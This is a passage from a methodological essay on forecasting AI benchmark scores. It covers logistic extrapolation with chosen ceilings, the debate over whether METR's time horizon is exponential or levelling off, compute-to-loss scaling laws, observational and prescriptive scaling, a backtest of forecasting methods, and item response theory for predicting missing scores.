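The forecaster begins by collecting every score that fits the question's terms, sorting them by date and keeping only those that beat all earlier ones. The benchmark version and harness should stay the same throughout. If nobody has beaten the best score for five months, a line that stops at the last record ignores that lack of progress. Epoch AI accounts for this in one version of its analysis by carrying the best score forward to every following day.

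Next comes the choice of curve. For a percentage score, a logistic curve is a sensible default, with a ceiling *L* taken from an audit of the tasks or, failing that, from a range of plausible values. The logit then needs a small change to allow for a ceiling below 100%:

*y* = ln(*s*/(*L* − *s*)).

Fitting a straight line *y* = *a* + *kt* by least squares gives the starting level *a* and the monthly gain *k*. The forecaster extends the line to the target date and converts the result back into a score:

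*s* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*y*)).

If progress clearly changed pace at some point, including older scores may make the forecast less accurate. On the three measures where progress accelerated, Epoch AI predicted later data best by fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. But dropping old scores leaves fewer points to fit, and there is no formula for how many to keep.

### OSWorld with two points

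The best score on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, was 24.5% at the end of 2024 and 72.6% at the end of 2025. Extrapolating in a straight line adds another 48.1 points in 2026, for a score of 120.7%, which is impossible.

On the logit scale with a ceiling of 100%, the two scores are −1.13 and 0.97, a gain of 2.10. Adding 2.10 again gives 3.07, or 95.6%. With a ceiling of 90%, the scores become −0.98 and 1.43, a gain of 2.41. Adding 2.41 again gives 3.84, or 88.1%.

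| Line through the two scores | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 72.6% | 96.7% | 120.7% |
| Logit, ceiling 100% | 72.6% | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| Logit, ceiling 90% | 72.6% | 84.0% | 88.1% |

The choice of ceiling changes the forecast for the end of 2026 by over 7 points, and the scores give no basis for choosing between the two. A line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit leaves no errors from which to estimate how far off the 88.1% forecast might be.

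OSWorld's July 2025 update also fell between the two scores, so part of the 48-point rise may reflect easier or better-specified tasks. A forecaster with access to an older model could run it on the new tasks to see how much the update changed its score. With the 66.3% first recorded for the end of 2025, the two logit lines would give about 92% and 86%.

Scores from the spring of 2026 fell a little below the lines. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in early March, when the lines were between 78% and 81%. In early April, Anthropic reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 80% on the line with the lower ceiling and 6 points below the straight line. Both are developers' own figures on the revised tasks. These scores fit the lower ceiling slightly better, but a few months of somewhat slower progress towards 100% would produce similar scores.

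### Why early scores cannot fix the ceiling

It is tempting to let the computer estimate the ceiling along with everything else. This works poorly until the scores have begun to level off. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential

*s*(*t*) ≈ *L*e^(−*kt*₀) · e^(*kt*).

The ceiling *L* and the midpoint *t*₀ affect the early part of the curve only through the factor *L*e^(−*kt*₀). If the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves later by ln(2)/*k*, this factor stays the same, and so does the early part of the curve.

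Two example curves both have *k* = 0.25 a month. One has a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint at 12 months, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint at 14.8 months.

| Month | Ceiling 45% | Ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 24 | 42.9% | 81.8% |

After six months, the curves are less than 1 point apart. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 8% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so no analysis of these scores could tell the curves apart. By month 24, the gap is 39 points. The date of the inflection point, when growth starts to slow (the midpoint of a logistic curve), is just as uncertain for the same reason.

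### Which curve fits best

Even with several years of scores, it is often unclear which curve to use. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three curves to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks, using data up to December 2025: a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve. The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but it starts to slow at about 37% of its ceiling rather than 50%, so it levels off more gradually. He compared the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for each extra parameter. Lower is better, and a difference of less than about 2 is usually too small to matter.

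| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, linear | Fitted ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

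The logistic and Gompertz curves fit almost equally well on all five benchmarks. Only two benchmarks clearly separate a straight line from the S-curves. The line fits better on MATH, by 7.5, and the S-curves fit better on GPQA Diamond, by about 13. For MMLU, Krakauer estimated the four parameters of his logistic curve from seven points, so the 94% ceiling is not very reliable.

The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is an impossible 104% because nothing in the procedure kept it below 100%. The straight lines that fit GSM8K and MATH best would also pass 100% if extended. The curve that best describes past scores can be a poor choice for a forecast, so the forecaster should set the ceiling from outside evidence and try more than one shape. Where the shapes predict different scores for the target date, the forecast's range should span those predictions.

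### Does METR's time horizon follow an exponential or an S-curve?

The best-known dispute over an AI trend concerns METR's 50% time horizon, a measure with no ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

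METR pays professionals to do software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* = *h*, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people and does not depend on how long the model takes.

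METR then plots the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date. The points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The original study found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found a similar doubling time, 196 days, for the full series when it enlarged the task suite in January. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before.

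Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the same data support a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the raw horizons, rather than their logarithms, for 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

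They also suggest why growth would look exponential before it stops. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. In their account, gains from reasoning kept the horizon growing when basic ability levelled off. They date the inflection point for basic ability to November 2024 and predict one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. After that, only another breakthrough of similar size would sustain exponential growth.

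This is a reasonable account of technology, but the errors provide little support for it. All of them come from the same 15 models that Ge and colleagues used for fitting, and the competing curves were fitted to minimise different quantities. Their logistic curve minimises squared errors in the horizon, which is also the quantity on which they compare the curves. This gives most of the weight to the few newest models with the longest horizons. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5.

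In the same comparison, a two-part version in which both parts grow exponentially had an error of 2,875, over eight times that of METR's simple exponential. The simple exponential is a special case of this version, with the boost from reasoning set to zero, so the more flexible version could not have done worse if both fits had minimised the same error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and the evaluation in-sample, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to prove a plateau. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

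METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, so the data would cover only the left side of a logistic curve, and small changes in the data could then produce "wildly different asymptotes". Astral Codex Ten lists earlier forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon, including repeated official projections that the growth of solar power was about to flatten. The essay also notes that the next model released after the analysis was far off the fitted curve.

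That next model was probably Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August. A curve with its midpoint in June should therefore level off at twice its June value, or roughly four hours. On the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours, which would raise the plateau to a little over five hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours.

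This is a large error for the logistic curve, but the measurement was very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could establish its upper limit. The seven-month exponential also did poorly. Starting from three hours in August 2025, it predicts about 5.4 hours for February 2026, less than half the estimate. If the true value were near the lower end of the interval, neither forecast would be far wrong.

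In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) showed how much these choices could change the estimate. It had just corrected an error that inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, and other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35% more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this is better than the model's real performance, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing its 50% point towards longer tasks. All of these estimates are still above the plateau.

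METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and too few of them are hard enough to measure the strongest models reliably. If the points bunch together near 16 hours, a reader could mistake the suite's limit for a slowdown in AI.

Reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is much less uncertain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human working times through the calculation. Systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all task lengths are twice too long, every horizon doubles, which raises the line on the logarithmic plot without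 changing its slope. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such errors by assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks, a possibility that the available data cannot test.

But equal ratios of task length may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Much of the progress from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to o1, at about 40, was in this easier range. Later gains took more improvement than the chart suggests, so it is harder to argue that progress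 has slowed since 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

Measurements up to May 2026 could not test the two-part model, because Ge and colleagues expected it to match METR's exponential until about July. Better evidence came on 20 November 2026, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a levelling-off in the summer of 2026, though a few months is a short time to detect one.

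The same update found models much weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related objection using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Horizons on real research work were far shorter than METR's trend would suggest, and OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. So the exponential has held up well for tasks that a computer can check, but a forecaster would need separate evidence to extend it to other work.

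### Past runs as a reference class

Forecasters can check a fitted curve against how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks. Measuring each rise as an average gain in logits per month makes benchmarks with different starting scores comparable. Of the benchmarks in the table below, scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's second set of puzzles. The table uses a ceiling of 100% for every benchmark.

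| Benchmark | Start | End | Months | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 | 0.58 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% (February 2026) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 7 | 0.18 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | 6.25% (July 2025) | 48% (May 2026) | 10 | 0.26 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% (end of 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) | 12 | 0.17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | 6 | 0.06 |
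| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (February 2026) | 95.0% (June 2026) | 4 | 0.38 |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified improved almost ten times more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-2 over roughly the same winter. Progress on SWE-bench Verified then sped up sixfold, while progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace. Extending the trend from ARC-AGI-2's first nine months to September 2026 gives a score of 99.7%. The actual score was less than 5 points lower, but this is weak evidence for the method, because almost any optimistic forecast comes within a few points near the ceiling. The share of tasks still unsolved was 5%, about 17 times the forecast 0.3%.

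Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is now 40%. In six months, it would reach 49% at the slowest pace in the table, about 65% at OSWorld's pace, and about 95% at the fastest. A forecaster with only two or three scores has little basis for a narrower range.

The range is probably still too optimistic, because every benchmark in the table became famous and its score rose a lot. Looking only at saturated benchmarks makes it seem that a score of 40% always leads to saturation within a year or two. It is better to choose benchmarks without regard to how they ended, for example by taking every one whose best score was between 30% and 50% on a given date, and to follow them all for the same number of months. That sample includes benchmarks that stalled and those that developers abandoned. For a benchmark on which models still score near zero, the comparison should include others that also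 started there, even if their scores have barely risen since, as with METR's task of designing a useful evaluation.

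## Predicting a score from training compute or from other benchmarks

Forecasters can predict a model's benchmark score from its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, or from its scores on other benchmarks. Both methods can use data from small and mediocre models as well as from the best. A curve through a benchmark's record scores leaves out every model that never held the record, and it does not show why the scores rose.

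### From compute to loss to a score

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Loss falls in a regular way as developers train larger models on more text. Researchers often describe it with the formula

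*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from many training runs, and *E* is the loss that would remain at any scale. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the formula ties loss to compute.

Developers choose *N* and *D* themselves, so they can test this relationship by experiment. That makes compute a more plausible cause of progress than the passage of time. But the formula predicts only loss. Benchmark scores depend on loss more loosely, roughly following an S-curve that starts near the score expected from guessing.

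Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) was an early test of the whole chain. Its author, David Owen, collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with compute spanning five orders of magnitude. The benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks from many contributors. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training text, then converted the loss into scaled compute, the least compute that could have reached it. The conversion matters because developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula's optimum so that it costs less to run, and raw compute would overstate such a model's ability. He then fitted S-curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of the larger models, which he had held out.

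For a tenfold increase in compute, the mean absolute error was 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, whose score is an average over a selection of difficult tasks. For single BIG-Bench tasks, it was 18 points, according to Owen's 2024 paper on the same work. Over half of the tasks had errors below 10%, so a minority with very large errors accounts for much of the average. Many of that minority were multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs models to have made some progress on a task, because scores that are all near zero give little indication of when a steep rise will begin.

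*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes two and a half years, and an eighteen-month forecast covers only a fourfold rise. Owen found that errors grew with the size of the increase in compute, so a forecaster who knew the compute of next year's models might have an error somewhat below 6 points on an average of this kind.

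Owen's curve predicted that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level, which he put at 80%, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute. To turn that amount of compute into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how fast developers will increase their spending, and the errors of the two forecasts combine.

### Why an average is easier to predict than its parts

If a forecast is 18 points too high for one task and 18 points too low for another, the forecast of their average is exactly right. With *n* tasks whose errors are independent and typically of size σ, the error of the average is typically about σ/√*n*. BIG-Bench Hard has about two dozen tasks, so if such errors were 18 points per task, the error of the average would be about 18/√24, or 3.7 points.

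The observed error was 6 points, which suggests that the tasks share part of their errors. A model may be better than its compute suggests because its developer had cleaner data, for example, and it will then beat the forecast on most tasks at once. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ),

and a correlation of only about 0.07 would produce 6 points. (This is a rough figure, since the 18 points cover all of BIG-Bench and not just the hard tasks.) Adding more tasks reduces the first term under the root but not the second, so even a huge suite would keep an error of nearly 5 points.

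An accurate forecast of the average doesn't make a single task easier to predict. A forecast of how well the next model finds security flaws would still be off by around 18 points. Most of the benchmarks that people bet on fall between these two cases. OSWorld has hundreds of tasks, but they all test computer use, so a model that is unexpectedly bad at reading screens will lose points on many of them at once. The 6-point error for the average is therefore not a safe estimate for a benchmark like this.

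### Does past improvement predict the next improvement?

The 2022 online post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* reported a result that would make forecasts for single tasks nearly hopeless. It compared each task's improvement from a small model to a medium one with its improvement from the medium model to a large one. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the tasks that improved quickly in the first step should also have improved quickly in the second. For DeepMind's Gopher, whose medium version had 7 billion parameters and large version 280 billion, the correlation was zero on both BIG-Bench and MMLU tasks. For Google's PaLM, improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in improvement from 62 to 540 billion. Switching from percentages to logits made no difference on the Gopher data.

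Several commenters blamed noise. Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, and retraining the same model would change its scores somewhat. One commenter added that the 62 tasks are not 62 independent observations, because they all come from the same pair of models. The commenter also said that two models cover too little of a curve that spans many orders of magnitude.

The author had a good answer to the first point. Noise alone should make the correlation negative, because the medium model's score counts towards both improvements with opposite signs. If it gets lucky on a task, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in each score, and let τ² be the variance across tasks of a true gain that repeats from one step to the next. The correlation between the two improvements is then

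(τ² − σ²)/(τ² + 2σ²).

Pure noise gives a correlation of −0.5, and the author found a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which were mostly guessing. But the formula also gives zero when τ equals σ. On a task with 100 questions and a score near 50%, σ is 5 points. If true gains varied by about 5 points from task to task, the correlation would therefore be zero even if those gains persisted.

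One commenter said that a correlation near zero means there is just enough signal to counteract the noise. The author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel every time, but they need not cancel exactly. With 60 tasks, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so true values of 0.2 or −0.2 would often be hard to tell from zero. The post is good evidence against projecting a single task's latest jump forward, but much weaker evidence against curves that use many models, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

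Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used more data and found plenty of regularity in benchmark scores. They gathered 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models in six families, each a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. They then trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, the network predicted them with a typical error below 5 points and explained over 95% of the variance in scores.

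However, hiding results at random makes the test easy, because the network might have to predict a model's score with two worked examples after training on the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. When Ye and colleagues hid every result for certain model families on certain tasks, the share of variance explained fell to 86%. Larger models' scores were harder to predict. The network also tended to overestimate scores, and in several cases it predicted a sudden jump in ability that did not occur. Even in the hardest of these tests, the training data included each family's results on other tasks and other families' results on each task. Ye and colleagues say they mainly studied interpolation, whereas next year's best model lies outside the data.

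### How marking breaks the link with compute

Benchmark scores change less regularly with training compute than loss does. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified one cause by following individual multiple-choice questions through each step of scoring. The study used twelve benchmarks and five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

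Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model gives to the right answer among all possible continuations of the text. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model scores 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

At the start of this process, compute predicts performance very well. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, that share fell to about 40%, and the final step weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

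Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It is marked correct if the other three options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but that for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Scores that give partial credit were little help. The Brier score, for example, measures the squared distance between the option probabilities and the truth, so it also depends on the wrong options.

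They also argue that averaging over questions does not remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one, and changes on other questions need not offset it. This is compatible with Owen's small error for averages, because some tasks beat their forecasts and others fell short, so his errors partly cancelled. If larger models give more probability to the same sort of wrong answer across a whole benchmark, the errors will all be in the same direction and the average will be wrong too.

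Many benchmarks in current forecasts are not multiple-choice. Models write programs for FrontierMath and repair code for SWE-bench Verified, with no list of wrong options, so this exact mechanism does not apply. But both tests give no partial credit, so a model can come much closer to a solution without gaining a point.

### Using other benchmarks as a measure of scale

Compute is also a less reliable predictor when the data come from several developers, because the same amount of compute can produce quite different models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, address this by putting a measure of general ability between compute and the score they want to predict. They call the approach observational because it uses existing models rather than training a series of new ones.

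The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column for each of several standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. In a table of 77 models from 21 families, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and reflects the tendency of their scores to rise together. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

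Let *S*ₘ be the list of components for model *m*, *C*ₘ its training compute and *y*ₘ its score on the benchmark of interest. Ruan and colleagues propose two relationships:

*S*ₘ ≈ θ_f · log(*C*ₘ) + ν_f,

logit(*y*ₘ) ≈ α + β · *S*ₘ.

The quantities θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently the developer of a family *f* turns compute into ability. The benchmark's own quantities, α and β, are the same for every family, so models from different developers can share one curve. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an *R*² above 0.9.

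To predict a score, a researcher computes the components from each model's ordinary benchmark results, fits α and β to weaker models' scores on the target test, and then inserts a stronger model's components. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks over many steps. They also predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Ten to twenty well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of their results.

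This is impressive, but GPT-4 already existed and its ordinary scores were an input to the prediction. For a model that nobody has built, the forecaster has to calculate the components from the first relationship, which requires θ_f and ν_f for a family that has no members yet. Pimpale and colleagues point out that using an existing family's values would make the forecasts too low, because those values leave out improvements in method from one family to the next.

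### What a given amount of compute can reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much these improvements matter over time. They studied scores near the top of the range rather than the average, asking what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute if the later stages of training go well. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and 2,400 models that they tested themselves, nearly all with openly available weights.

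For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*))),

where *z* is the logarithm of compute, *y*₀ is the lowest level and *L* is the height of the rise above it. They chose the 98% line because the single best score at each level of compute is often an outlier. For 10²⁴ operations, the curves give the following scores.

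| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | less so in the earliest comparison |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Lvl 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | no, it kept rising |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% | yes |

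To judge stability, Zhang and colleagues divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models from the next fell below it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin allows up to 4% of new models to exceed the curve, twice the intended share, and the test does not measure by how much they exceed it. Zhang and colleagues also compared the periods only over the range of compute they had in common. The result therefore shows that later models reached about the same limit as earlier models with the same compute, but it does not test whether the curve can predict scores for models with far more compute than any before.

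Across all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. On a stricter measure that also penalises distance from the line, the S-curve was about a fifth better, so compute helps, but less than one might expect.

Mathematics is the clear exception to this stability. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Models of the same size now train on more text and so use more compute, which explains part of both rises. But by the 6*ND* rule, a model of this size reaches 10²⁴ operations with about 13 trillion tokens, and the attainable MATH Lvl 5 score in the table for that much compute is only 53.9%. A developer who had planned around that figure could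 have underestimated the attainable score by about 40 points.

The newly tested models, some from as late as March 2026, confirmed the pattern. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most tasks, with the main exceptions in mathematics. A forecaster can therefore trust a relationship between compute and scores for longer on tests of knowledge than on tests of the skills that developers are improving through later training, which are the skills most people want forecasts of.

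### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues compared several of these ideas using 38 models with results on the same six benchmarks, and tried to predict the scores of the best models from earlier ones. Their one-step methods fit an S-curve from compute or release date to the benchmark score. Their two-step methods fit a straight line from compute or release date to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from ability to the score.

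The two measures of ability were the first principal component of scores on the other benchmarks and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when people pick its answer.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that models rated 1,200 score 20% on a benchmark and models rated 1,300 score 50%, a difference of 1.39 logits. If the best rating is now 1,300 and rises by 10 points a month, it will reach 1,400 in ten months, and the curve gives a score of 80%. If the rating rises half as fast, the forecast for that date drops to 67%, so an error in forecasting the rating carries over into the forecast score.

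For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean square error, which weights large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
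| Through Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The most accurate approach used release date to predict the first principal component, then used that component to predict the score. Release date probably worked well because later models benefit from better methods as well as more compute. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, since few models in each group were among the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months, far shorter than the forecasts people usually want.

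For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the method based on Elo ratings, because nearly every leading model has one. They published their forecasts for January 2026 about ten months in advance. The forecast scores with a simple harness were 54% on SWE-bench Verified, 55% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench. With the best harnesses available, they were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench.

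The best published score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81% that winter, 6 points below the forecast, which is a decent result and well within the errors of the backtest. The forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%, and a lower ceiling to allow for faulty tasks would probably have brought it closer. The best score was also predicted to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Fable 5 had passed 90% by June. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it assumes a plain harness, which isn't used for record scores.

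The forecast for RE-Bench was much less accurate. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is 0.40 above the forecast, or about a quarter of the scale, whose maximum Pimpale and colleagues set at 1.67. That score covers only five of the seven problems, so the comparison is rough. They had expected models to reach the human experts' level of 1 around December 2026, a year too late. Their 95% interval included the right date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, wide enough to include almost any plausible outcome.

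They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the computation that reasoning models use for each answer. The RE-Bench result fits that warning, but the SWE-bench result does not. The number of data points may matter more, since they had 17 models of their own and a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified but only eight models for RE-Bench.

### A missing score is easier to predict than a future one

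Some of the most accurate predictions in this field concern models that already exist. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not taken, with a mean absolute error of less than 7%. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6%.

They could do this because they knew a great deal about the questions. They had run 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and from the answers they estimated how hard each question is. The simplest version of their approach, item response theory, gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

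*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − δ))),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. (The ECI uses a similar idea for whole benchmarks.) Krumdick and colleagues extended this to several abilities at once, with one general ability that affects every question. When a new model arrives, only its abilities are unknown. Their program estimates these from a few answers and picks each next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. By also favouring questions that need short answers, they cut the cost of reaching a 7% error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

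The test models were a random selection of the 65, so the program had often learned from models newer or stronger than the ones it had to predict. The main results also leave out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. An error of 7% under these conditions does not show that the method can forecast next year's scores as accurately.

A future model hasn't answered any questions yet, so the forecaster has to predict its ability, θ, rather than estimate it from answers. This is the hard part, and the question difficulties are useful only once it is done. Even then, they may not carry over to the new model, because a new training method can make some kinds of question much easier while barely affecting others. If the benchmark is also new, the difficulties are unknown.

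Predicting missing scores is still useful to a forecaster in the weeks after a release. If a question depends on Epoch AI's own test of a model, and the developer has so far published results only on other benchmarks, those results narrow the range of likely scores considerably. Ye and colleagues found that 16 BIG-Bench tasks picked at random predicted a new model family's remaining scores as well as the 24 in their version of BIG-Bench Hard, and that the best small sets covered many different kinds of task. A developer's results on five coding tests are therefore less useful for predicting a science score than one result each in coding, mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

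### Undisclosed compute and longer reasoning

Outsiders now find it harder to forecast the best score from training compute, because developers no longer publish the compute used for most leading models. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates in their forecasts for this reason. Zhang and colleagues could extend their analysis to leading closed models only where an estimate of compute was available.

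Guessing a model's training compute adds a lot of uncertainty to a forecast. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a benchmark score from 20% to 50%, an estimate that is off by a factor of three shifts the prediction by about 0.66 logits, so a forecast of 50% could instead have been 34% or 66%. This adds to the error the forecast would have even if the forecaster knew the compute exactly.

More fundamentally, training compute no longer determines the score as closely as it did. The compute figures in these studies cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while it answers. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness varied widely with the effort setting alone, which no curve based on training compute could have predicted.

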